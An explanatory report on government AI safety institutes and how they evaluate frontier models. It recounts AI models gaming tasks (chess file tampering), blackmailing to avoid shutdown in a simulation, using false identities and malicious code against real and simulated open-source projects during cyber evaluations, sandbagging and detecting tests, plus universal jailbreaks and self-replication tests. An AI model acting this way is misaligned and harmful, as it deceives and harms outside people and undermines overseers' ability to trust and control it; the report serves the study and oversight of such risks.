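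The move may make it easier for CAISI's testers to influence the decision than it was through NIST, because the NSA's director has to consult both Kratsios and Cairncross, for whom they would work. Supporters told ABC News that the move might also bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that politics would affect its judgements and that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The reported halt to publication gives some support to the fear of suppression, but it is not evidence that officials altered results.

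The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, ranks higher still and reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its four leaders, none of whom comes from the Commerce Department, are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

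Trump gave the Force the job of coordinating federal policy and dealing with companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. The Force could still affect CAISI's work considerably. Daws reports that Clayton may allow the industry to set up its own organisation for safety and security standards. Companies might then look to that body for the voluntary standards that CAISI now helps them write, leaving CAISI with only the testing.

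It has also been difficult to get documents from the White House. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for papers on the testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September 2026. But in early November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

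## What does Australia's AI Safety Institute do?

Australia's AI Safety Institute studies what advanced AI can do and what harm it causes, tests some models, and passes what it learns to ministers and regulators. It is the youngest of the three institutes and has the smallest budget. The government announced it on 25 November 2025, two years after Britain founded the first.

### Why Australia took two years

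Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and the Seoul Declaration in 2024, but neither required a country to set up an institute. Australia became a founding member of the international network in November 2024 without having an institute.

The delay probably came from the government's original plan to write new rules for AI. InnovationAus reported that the 2024 budget provided about A$40 million for AI. This included A$15.7 million over two years for policy and regulatory work while the government finished what was to be Australia's first dedicated AI regulation. That year the government also announced an advisory body to develop mandatory guardrails. Dudley-Nicholson reports in *AI on a budget* that the institute replaced that body. When the institute was announced, Information Age noted that the Business Council of Australia and the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences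 and Engineering had already called for one.

By late 2025 ministers preferred to rely on laws that Australia already had. The Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the National AI Plan of December 2025, leaves AI harms to the agencies that already oversee fields such as consumer protection and medical devices. Those agencies know their own fields but may know little about frontier models, so the plan gave them the institute as a technical adviser. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' briefing *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025) calls the institute a key element of Australia's approach to regulating AI. Officials finished the briefing the day before the announcement, and the department later released it under freedom of information law.

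Australia relied on existing law for less than a year. In November 2026, after OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal, Albanese announced mandatory standards and a regulator to enforce them, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

### Its goals and its teams

Australia's AI Safety Institute lists three goals in *About us*: to analyse and test new models and applications, to support regulators and agencies in responding to risks and harms, and to shape the development and international governance of AI in Australia's interests.

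The institute is supposed to track both the "upstream" risks and the "downstream" harms that the National AI Plan distinguishes. Upstream risks come from a model's abilities, such as writing malicious software, and from how developers build and train it. Downstream harms are what people experience when somebody uses the system, such as losing welfare payments because of a wrong automated decision.

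Kate Conroy, the head of Australia's AI Safety Institute, plans to address frontier risks as well as harms that already affect Australians, particularly the most vulnerable, according to *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026). That is a lot for a small body to cover. By contrast, UK AISI narrowed its work in 2025 and no longer focuses on bias.

The institute is a branch of the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division. When officials briefed ministers in February 2026, they planned four teams. Only one would test models and do technical research. Another would look for emerging risks and harms. A third would advise agencies on good practice and deal with outside experts and the intelligence agencies. The fourth would handle requests from regulators and track what the regulators did about each problem.

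Companies and the public will mostly hear from the institute through the National AI Centre, another part of the department, which turns the institute's findings into practical guidance. The plan also commits the institute to publishing safety research.

### Can it make companies obey the law?

The day after the announcement, the trade publication techpartner.news ran Pollock (2025), *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*, a headline that misleadingly suggested Australia had created a regulator. Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions seems to have expected something similar, since he welcomed the institute's "capability to hold developers accountable".

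Journalists did not invent this. The wording came from the ministers' own press release, and the government has since moved away from it.

| Date | Official source | The institute's part in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 | Ministers' announcement | Will have "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law" |
| 2 December 2025 | National AI Plan | Will support existing regulators with independent advice, so that they can ensure compliance |
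| February 2026 | Department's briefing to ministers | "Not a compliance or enforcement body"; "no statutory powers" |
| 7 July 2026 | Speech by the assistant minister, Andrew Charlton | Works with regulators "without being a regulator itself" |

The later descriptions are the accurate ones. If the institute found that medical software gave dangerous advice, for example, it could explain the fault to the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical devices. That agency would decide whether to use its own powers. The institute would then record what it had done. If no regulator had suitable powers, the institute could advise ministers to change the law. Under the National AI Plan, regulators are expected to report such gaps to the institute.

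### Money and people

The Australian Government's *Policy decisions taken since the 2025 PEFO*, the official list of budget measures, lists A$29.8 million for the institute over the four financial years from 2025–26 to 2028–29, then A$7.9 million a year. (Australian financial years begin in July.) Press reports usually give the four-year total as A$29.9 million, which is what the yearly amounts add up to because of rounding.

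| Financial year | Budget (A$ million) |
|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 3.6 |
| 2026–27 | 10.5 |
| 2027–28 | 7.8 |
| 2028–29 | 8.0 |

The budget therefore falls by about a quarter after its second year. Some of the 2026–27 money may be for one-off equipment purchases, but the government has not planned for the institute to grow after that.

In a Senate hearing in June 2026, the independent senator David Pocock asked why Australia was spending so much less than Britain and Canada. Australia spends an average of A$7.5 million a year. Dudley-Nicholson put the British institute's budget at A$120 million a year, about 16 times as much, and other estimates are higher. Canada's spending is much closer to Australia's, at A$50 million over five years, or A$10 million a year. Singapore spends about A$11 million a year, according to Weatherall.

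Tim Ayres, the industry minister, told Pocock that the institute had received "substantial investment" and would get stronger over time. Others want it to get much more money. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, argued for up to A$100 million a year in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026). She presented this as industrial policy as well as protection, because it could make Australia a leader in AI safety.

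Conroy is a philosopher and a reservist who led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on AI. The government appointed her in May 2026 without a public announcement, which Pocock also criticised. Her position is fairly junior for someone whose counterparts include the directors of UK AISI. The department planned to appoint a head at Band 1, the lowest of the three main grades of Australia's senior executive service. AAP reported that Paul Salmon, a professor of safety science, was due to join her in July as research lead. The staff include people who have worked at UK AISI and Google DeepMind, and the institute was still recruiting in June.

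### Was in-house testing ready by 30 April 2026?

Little of the institute existed when ministers announced it. In the November briefing, officials told them that the department had the foundations of a system for monitoring risks and harms, and was already working with other countries on AI safety. It still had to hire technical specialists and buy computer systems for testing. Officials warned that this would take several months and that work would slow over the summer holidays. They expected in-house testing of frontier AI, one of the more complex parts, to be operational by 30 April 2026. In February, they still expected the institute to begin operating in April.

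The institute probably missed the date. Conroy was not appointed until May, and the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), published on 25 May, describes the institute as "currently being established". Charlton announced in early July that testing had begun in the institute's "first month of operations", but he did not say which month that was.

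He also said that the institute was testing models "with technical partners", which is not quite what officials had promised. Its partners include the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, and CSIRO, the national science agency. Working with them makes sense because both have skills that a new branch of a ministry lacks. But if the partners supply most of the equipment and expertise, the institute doesn't yet have the capability of its own that the department described. The institute says it has in-house specialists but doesn't specify which tests they can run alone.

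### "A national testing capability"

Charlton's *AI Safety Forum*, a speech given in Sydney, is the fullest public account of the institute's work. MLex's *AI safety not the brake on opportunity but the enabler* (2026) dates the speech to 7 July. "We are not building a think tank," Charlton said. "We are building a national testing capability."

Charlton spent most of the speech arguing for testing models early, while their failures are still confined to the laboratory, and gave three examples of such failures. In 2016 an OpenAI system learned to drive a boat in circles in a racing game, because it scored more points by hitting targets than by finishing. In 2025 researchers told a leading model to beat a powerful chess program, and when the model was losing, it altered the files that recorded the positions of the pieces. In a simulation the same year, a model discovered that an executive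 planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of trials. Charlton acknowledged that the researchers had designed this scenario to provoke bad behaviour and that nobody had seen it happen in the real world.

The examples support Charlton's argument that testing can reveal behaviour that developers didn't intend. They aren't evidence of the institute's own testing, because other people had done all three experiments before Australia announced the institute. Charlton claimed that the institute was "already inside the engine rooms of frontier AI", but he named no model or developer and gave no results. Any paying customer can test a model that is already on sale, so his claim doesn't show that a company had let Australians examine one before release.

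Charlton gave more detail about two research projects. The first, with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, examines what happens when many AI agents interact. Charlton compared this to city traffic, where every driver can obey the rules and still end up in a jam. If a business's purchasing agent accepts a false message from a supplier's agent, it may pass the error on to other agents, and no single company can see the whole chain. The two institutes are developing a framework for understanding such risks.

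CSIRO leads the second project, with support from the institute and British partners. It studies how people can oversee and check very capable AI systems when there is too much work to inspect all of it. Charlton expected results later in 2026.

Australia has also contributed to several joint tests by the international network. These examined how countries test general-purpose models, how AI performs in different languages, and whether AI agents leak data or assist fraud and cyber-attacks. The institute credits this work to Australia and its researchers, and some of it may have been done before the institute existed. In its general account of its work, the institute does not name any model it has tested alone, whereas CAISI has published assessments of several Chinese models.

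### What developers and other institutes share with it

The institute has some agreements with developers, but they provide for much less than those CAISI has signed. The Australian Government (2026) published a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April, signed by Ayres and Amodei. It provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with the institute and other safety bodies, to build a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks. It does not mention access to models, before or after release, and most of it is about other matters, such as data centres, energy and start-ups.

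Anthropic (2026) said it would share its findings on new capabilities and risks with the institute and take part in joint safety evaluations. It may well do both, but the memorandum does not include joint evaluations and is a statement of intent with no legal effect.

A memorandum between the Australian Government and Microsoft (2026), signed on 23 April, has the same legal status but is more detailed about research. Microsoft will discuss with the institute how to evaluate dangerous capabilities. It also intends to work with the institute on emotional dependence on companion chatbots, especially among young people. This research could be valuable because Microsoft knows how people use its products. However, Microsoft doesn't commit to giving the institute an unreleased model either.

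By late 2026 Australian officials and politicians wanted more than this. A parliamentary committee recommended that companies be allowed to train models in Australia only if they give the security agencies early access to new models, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* suggested exchanging staff with frontier developers. Secondments might teach Australian officials things that a formal exchange of documents would not, but the companies would have to agree.

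For now, the institute depends heavily on other countries' methods and experience. Its May agreement with UK AISI also provides for joint research, and Charlton said the British institute's experience would "flow directly" into Australia's. But Australia won't necessarily receive the results of UK AISI's model tests, some of which are held in confidence.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) allows the two countries to exchange tools, evaluations and staff, and they planned to agree a programme of work within 180 days. But the memorandum is not binding, provides no money and does not authorise either side to share security-classified information. If Canada's government classified a discovery its testers had made about biological weapons, the testers would need some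 other arrangement before they could tell their Australian colleagues.

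## How is a government evaluation of a model carried out?

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. UK AISI and CAISI don't follow a single procedure, but most of their tests go through the same stages, from choosing a risk to reporting a result. One example is The Last Ones, which both institutes have used. It is the simulated attack on a company network that Claude Mythos was the first model to complete.

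### Choosing a risk and agreeing access

Testers begin with a possible harm, such as a criminal using a model to break into a company's network, and ask what test result would change a decision. France's institute recommends settling that question first when time, computing power and staff are short. In the AI Security Institute's summary, the advice is to start with light tests and go deeper only if they pick up a signal.

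The developer of a closed model has to agree to the test. In July 2026, Narayan told Parliament that UK AISI was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release (eWeek, 2026, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*). That September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had examined them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

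Testers usually access a closed model over a remote connection and rarely receive a copy of it. They send tasks to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, and receive its answers. The public may later use a different version.

### Designing the tasks

Testers cannot let a model attack a real company, so they build a substitute. For a test called The Last Ones, experts built a simulated network of about 20 machines in four sections, with vulnerabilities that form a 32-step chain. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete the chain without human help. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

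Testers call this kind of environment a cyber range. It shows whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack. When a model gets stuck, though, testers can't easily tell whether it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of its plan. UK AISI also has a suite of 96 tasks that test particular skills, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code.

A model may behave differently inside a finished product that adds search tools and a company's filters. Singapore's institute has written guidance for the international network on testing the whole system, which means building realistic environments and examining both the result and how the system reached it. This takes more work than questioning a model directly, but it tests something closer to what customers use.

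### Drawing out the model's best performance

A tester learns little from one failed attempt, because a criminal with a month to work will try many ways of using a model. Testers therefore try to get the model to perform as well as it can, which they call "elicitation". They rewrite its instructions, give it tools and improve the scaffold, the software around the model that lets it use those tools and split a long job into parts.

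UK AISI once spent two weeks improving the scaffold for a leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the institute's best scaffold, a model also needed about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate. Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and testers limit how many it may use on each attempt. The standard limit for The Last Ones is 100 million.

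### Why testers need versions with fewer safeguards

If a model refuses to attack a simulated network, the testers still don't know whether it could have succeeded. Its ability matters because safeguards can fail. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to comply with many kinds of harmful request, for every system whose safeguards it has tested. Users can often remove the safeguards from an open-weight model themselves.

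Developers therefore usually supply a version of the model for these tests without classifiers, which are separate filters that detect and block dangerous activity. The results indicate what an attacker might manage after getting past the safeguards, and they overstate what an ordinary customer can do.

Testers examine a model's safeguards separately from its abilities, by posing as attackers and recording how much time and skill they need to get past the safeguards. A government needs to measure both, because a dangerous ability behind a strong safeguard may be a smaller immediate risk than a less dangerous ability that anyone can reach in ten minutes.

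### Repeated attempts and the margin of error

The same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat the task. Suppose a model succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts. Its success rate is 60%, but another 20 attempts would probably give a different figure. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

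Here p is the observed rate (0.6), n is the number of attempts (20) and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The formula gives 0.584 plus or minus 0.197, or about 39% to 78%, so the model's true success rate could be below half or close to four in five. If the model had succeeded in 120 of 200 attempts, the observed rate would still be 60%, but the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. A set of different tasks needs another method because some are harder than others. UK AISI usually runs each task 10 times, works out each task's success rate, and calculates the margin of error from how much those rates vary.

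The standard error, the usual measure of sampling uncertainty, depends heavily on how it is calculated. If a model attempts each of 10 tasks 10 times, always solving five of them and never solving the other five, its average is 50%. Treating the 100 attempts as independent would give a standard error of 5 percentage points. UK AISI's method gives about 17 points, because the testers have seen only 10 tasks, and a different 10 might have included more that the model could solve. Repeating the same tasks more times would do little to reduce this error, so the testers would need more tasks.

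### Scoring, comparing and reporting

Cyber tasks are relatively easy to score. Testers can hide a short piece of text, called a flag, where the model can reach it only by carrying out part of the attack. A program then checks whether the model has found it. In tests on a simulated network, called a cyber range, testers also count the steps the model completes.

Written answers need more judgement. UK AISI uses language models to score each set of biology laboratory instructions out of ten. A score below five means an essential part is missing. Scientists have followed some of the instructions in a real laboratory to check the scores. Automated judges can be wrong, and UK AISI says checking them remains a significant part of its work on methods.

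A score means little without a comparison. Testers may give the same questions to human experts, estimate how long an expert would take, or run earlier models on the same tasks. These comparisons are fair only if the conditions match. The international network's guidance therefore covers the settings testers use to produce answers and the rules they use to score them.

The last stage is the report. UK AISI published its first overview in December 2025, after two years of tests. Until then, it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also withholds details of its most dangerous tasks, so outsiders can't repeat those tests.

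### The software behind the tests

UK AISI released Inspect, its open-source evaluation framework, in 2024. It handles the routine parts of a test, such as giving a model instructions and tools, holding a conversation over several turns and having another model grade the answers. The institute has since added a collection of ready-made tests and a toolkit for sandboxes, computer environments where agents can work without reaching other systems.

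Long tests produce more text than people can easily read, and a score alone doesn't show how a model got its answer. AISI has released two tools to help with this. Inspect Scout helps testers analyse transcripts, and Transect helps them follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the record. A third tool, optstop, saves computing power by stopping a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough and continuing where the uncertainty is still high.

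The software is public, but the institute keeps some of its test questions secret. A private evaluator could adopt the institute's methods but would still lack those questions and the institute's access to unreleased models.

### The main test areas, and two years of results

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together tests of more than 30 systems since November 2023. It came out on 18 December 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), and covers models released up to October 2025. Its figures are therefore already old, but it is a good guide to what the institute tests and how.

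The institute sorts its cyber attack tasks by the experience a person would need. Apprentice tasks suit someone with one to three years in the field, and expert tasks require at least ten. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks. By the time of the report, the best models completed 50% on average, and in 2025 the institute tested the first model to complete any expert task. Models still did badly on cyber ranges, where they had to succeed at several stages in a row.

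To test knowledge of chemistry and biology, the institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject and gave them to people with doctorates or equivalent experience. These experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models' biology score was about 60% higher than the experts', which works out at roughly 61% of the marks.

A model that answers questions correctly may not help someone do the work, so the institute also studied people. It asked non-experts to write instructions for recovering a virus, some with the help of frontier models and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high for those with a model, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. This is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, it would imply a success rate of about 54% in the other group. The comparison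 is more useful than an exam score because it measures what the model adds to the information people can already find. It covers only written plans, although the institute reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

Tests of autonomous behaviour measure how much a model can do without a person directing it. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they did so more than 40% of the time. The institute also tests skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power. On 11 tests of these skills, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. The tests are simplified, and models did worst at the later stages, including keeping a copy running. The institute thought models were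 unlikely to succeed at copying themselves in the real world.

To test safeguards, the institute timed how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The expert needed 10 minutes for the older system, using a known weakness, and more than seven hours for the newer one, which required a new method. Developers had improved their protection against biological misuse, but the institute found that safeguards remained much easier to defeat in many systems and for other types of harmful request.

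The institute also found that safeguards do not improve automatically as models become more capable. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. Developers' effort seemed to matter much more.

The report names no models or companies. A minister can use it to learn how fast AI abilities are growing, but a hospital can't use it to choose the safer of two products, and the public can't tell which developer's system was defeated in ten minutes.

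### How far behind are open-weight models?

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, names models. The institute wanted to know how long defenders have after a closed model gains a new hacking ability before an open-weight model gains it too.

It gave each model 70 of its narrow tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then looked for the earlier closed model with the most similar results. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

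Both did less well on The Last Ones, where the institute averaged 10 runs per model. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that was also seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier. The institute based its estimate of four to seven months on how GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two, did on both kinds of test. The earlier estimate of six to ten months came from internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

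The direction is plausible, but the estimate is based on very few models. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, and the institute regards the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. The results also don't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the much stronger closed models of April 2026.

Cost may matter as much to a defender as the gap. At advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either of the Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, a criminal could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though all of them might fail if the model is too weak.

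### A joint test of a Chinese model

CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published their first results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with American models and with GLM-5.2.

One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack, and it gets partial credit for reaching milestones. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious milestone is running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 reached it for none of the 41 vulnerabilities, whereas the most capable models reached it for 20 on average.

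On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts. In earlier tests, only four publicly released models, all closed, had completed it even once.

The institutes also placed the models on a single scale of cyber ability, using an approach inspired by item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that accounts for how hard each question is. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91%. Kimi K3's place on the scale is less certain than the others' because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

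The testers switched off the American models' safeguards but didn't need to switch off Kimi K3's, because those did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison of ability is therefore reasonably fair, but the public versions of the American models are harder to misuse than their scores suggest, while Kimi K3's score is close to what any user could get.

### Zero Energy

By late 2026 the best models solved The Last Ones often enough that it was becoming less useful for comparing them. UK AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 December it published results from the hardest so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

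Unlike The Last Ones, the Zero Energy range has no route planted by its designers for an attacker to find. The institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team explains in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Zero Energy tests whether a model can find its own way through a business network whose design has been through a security review. This is much closer to the problem a real attacker faces.

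OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

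The number of runs is small, but the Wilson formula shows how much they can still tell us:

| Test | Model | Completed runs that succeeded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra solved this range every time, which is strong evidence that it can usually solve it. GPT-6 Astra also solved it every time, so the result doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is better. The range can no longer measure improvement over a model that always solves it, so the institute will need another.

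The result also may not predict real attacks, because the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, its failures suggest that the error can't fully explain the result. Still, the National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

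### The testing incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. AI agents in a cyber evaluation had been acting against real people and organisations. The institute stopped the runs within about an hour and published its *Incident Report* a week later. OpenAI, by comparison, took more than two months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

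The evaluation compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. Agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

The worst of these actions was an attempt to get malicious code into a piece of open-source software. The agent created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

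The testers had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and the agents did not break out of their sandbox. The testers had also switched off the developers' classifiers to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no instruction to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need one. Nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened.

Mistakes in the setup only partly explain why agents went beyond the intended task. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by doing so. But agents also went beyond the task in runs with correct instructions.

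The institute can't say when an agent understood that its actions were real. Either the agent knew and was willing to deceive people to finish a test, or it mistook real people for part of an exercise. The second possibility is also worrying in a system with access to the internet.

The one-in-five figure comes from runs that took place under unusual conditions and weren't independent, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that Mythos 5 will misbehave elsewhere. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. The error calculation for 12 successes in 20 attempts would therefore be misleading here.

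UK AISI suspended its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had restricted internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and changed how it designs them, and was ready to resume most of its work. The incident is embarrassing for an institute that advises others on safety, but it also produced some of the year's clearest evidence of how a capable agent may behave when given a hard task and few restrictions.

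### A test before release

After the incident, the institute needed a way to test whether a new model would behave the same way without risking a repeat. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Petri, a tool that uses language models to simulate the whole scenario, so the tested model's actions can't affect the real world. The institute ran the test before the model's public release and published the results on 28 September 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. This appears to be the most recent published test that either UK AISI or CAISI has described as pre-release.

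The testers asked the model only to complete a cyber evaluation, then checked whether it went beyond the task. This measured what the model tends to do, whereas Zero Energy measures what it can do when told to attack. The testers had again switched off the classifiers, which might otherwise have blocked the behaviour they were looking for.

GPT-6 Astra created false identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It carried out supply-chain attacks like these in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

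The comparison between models is more informative than the percentage itself, because the percentage depends on the scenarios the testers chose, and they chose ones that might provoke the behaviour. If a newer model shows the behaviour more often than its predecessors, the developer can act on that warning before release, which is the main reason for testing at that stage.

### What the tests cannot show

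When a model completes a task in an evaluation, this proves that it can do so under the test conditions, but a failure is much harder to interpret because a better tester, or the same tester with more time, might have gotten the model to succeed.

Evaluators often have little time. Irregular, a private security firm that evaluates models, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its typical turnaround is 48 to 72 hours. That may be enough to run an existing set of tasks, but it is too short for two weeks of work on a scaffold, as in UK AISI's experiment, whereas criminals have no such deadline once a model is on sale.

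Computing limits can also hide a model's ability. Lyptus Research, which studies AI's hacking skills, measured the length of task that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete. The result rose from 3.1 hours of human work with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. A report based on the smaller limit would therefore have understated the model's ability by a factor of more than three. UK AISI acknowledges that it may be underestimating what models can do, because it often can't retrain a model for a particular task and doesn't always build a special scaffold.

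A model may also recognise that it is being tested and sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on the evaluation and showing greater ability later. Models can sandbag when told to. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests for signs that models had sandbagged without being told to, and found none. In a few cases, though, models recognised the test and behaved differently.

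That search is only partly reassuring, because it relied on an automated monitor that looked for models writing about an intention to underperform, and a model might underperform deliberately without writing about it. The institute also looked for signs of deception in models' internal activity. This worked well on small models, but both methods became less accurate on a larger model with a more complicated task, partly because honest mistakes can look like deliberate ones.

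Hiding the test from the model is difficult too. In April 2026 the institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to conceal where it was. The agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its human operators and a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Scores can be too high as well as too low. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds a shortcut to the answer, its score overstates the skill the task was meant to measure, though the ability to find shortcuts may be worrying in itself. Testers have to read the transcripts to tell whether a model used a shortcut.

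Results also go out of date quickly, because a test of one checkpoint doesn't establish what a later one can do, even under the same product name. In May 2026, a month after its first report on Mythos Preview, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the model. The new checkpoint solved The Last Ones in six of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range that no model had completed before, in three of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

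Tests run shortly before release also miss problems that arise earlier inside the company. In October 2026, the institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that risks were now emerging during development.

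## How well does voluntary access work?

Voluntary access has let UK AISI and CAISI examine many of the most capable models before the public could use them. This access lasts only as long as the developer agrees. Britain's access also depends on the US government, as a reported White House request to developers showed in September 2026.

### What developers have promised

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reached an understanding with a group of governments that states would help test the next generation of models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. The understanding was not legally binding and did not specify models or dates. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not let the British institute test a model before release.

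Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to assess its models' risks before deploying them and to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025 that defined how much risk it would consider intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model below that level, it promised not to develop or deploy it. That is close to a promise that a bad test result will stop a release, but each company sets its own limit and decides whether a model has crossed it.

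The Seoul text is weaker on outside testing. Companies agreed to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", and the text mentions independent evaluators and the companies' "home governments" as possible sources. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the home government is the US, so either company can show a new model to CAISI but not to UK AISI and still keep to the wording.

Governments have since signed memoranda with individual companies. Britain signed one with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. Both are statements of intent without legal force, and they cover economic growth and public services as well as security. Australia's memoranda with Anthropic and Microsoft provide for sharing information but not for access to unreleased models. CAISI's agreements with five developers are closer to working arrangements for testing.

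### What the access agreements contain

The public knows the agreements mainly from announcements and from what companies and institutes have mentioned since.

| Term | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| When do testers get the model? | Before release, for some models | Before and after release |
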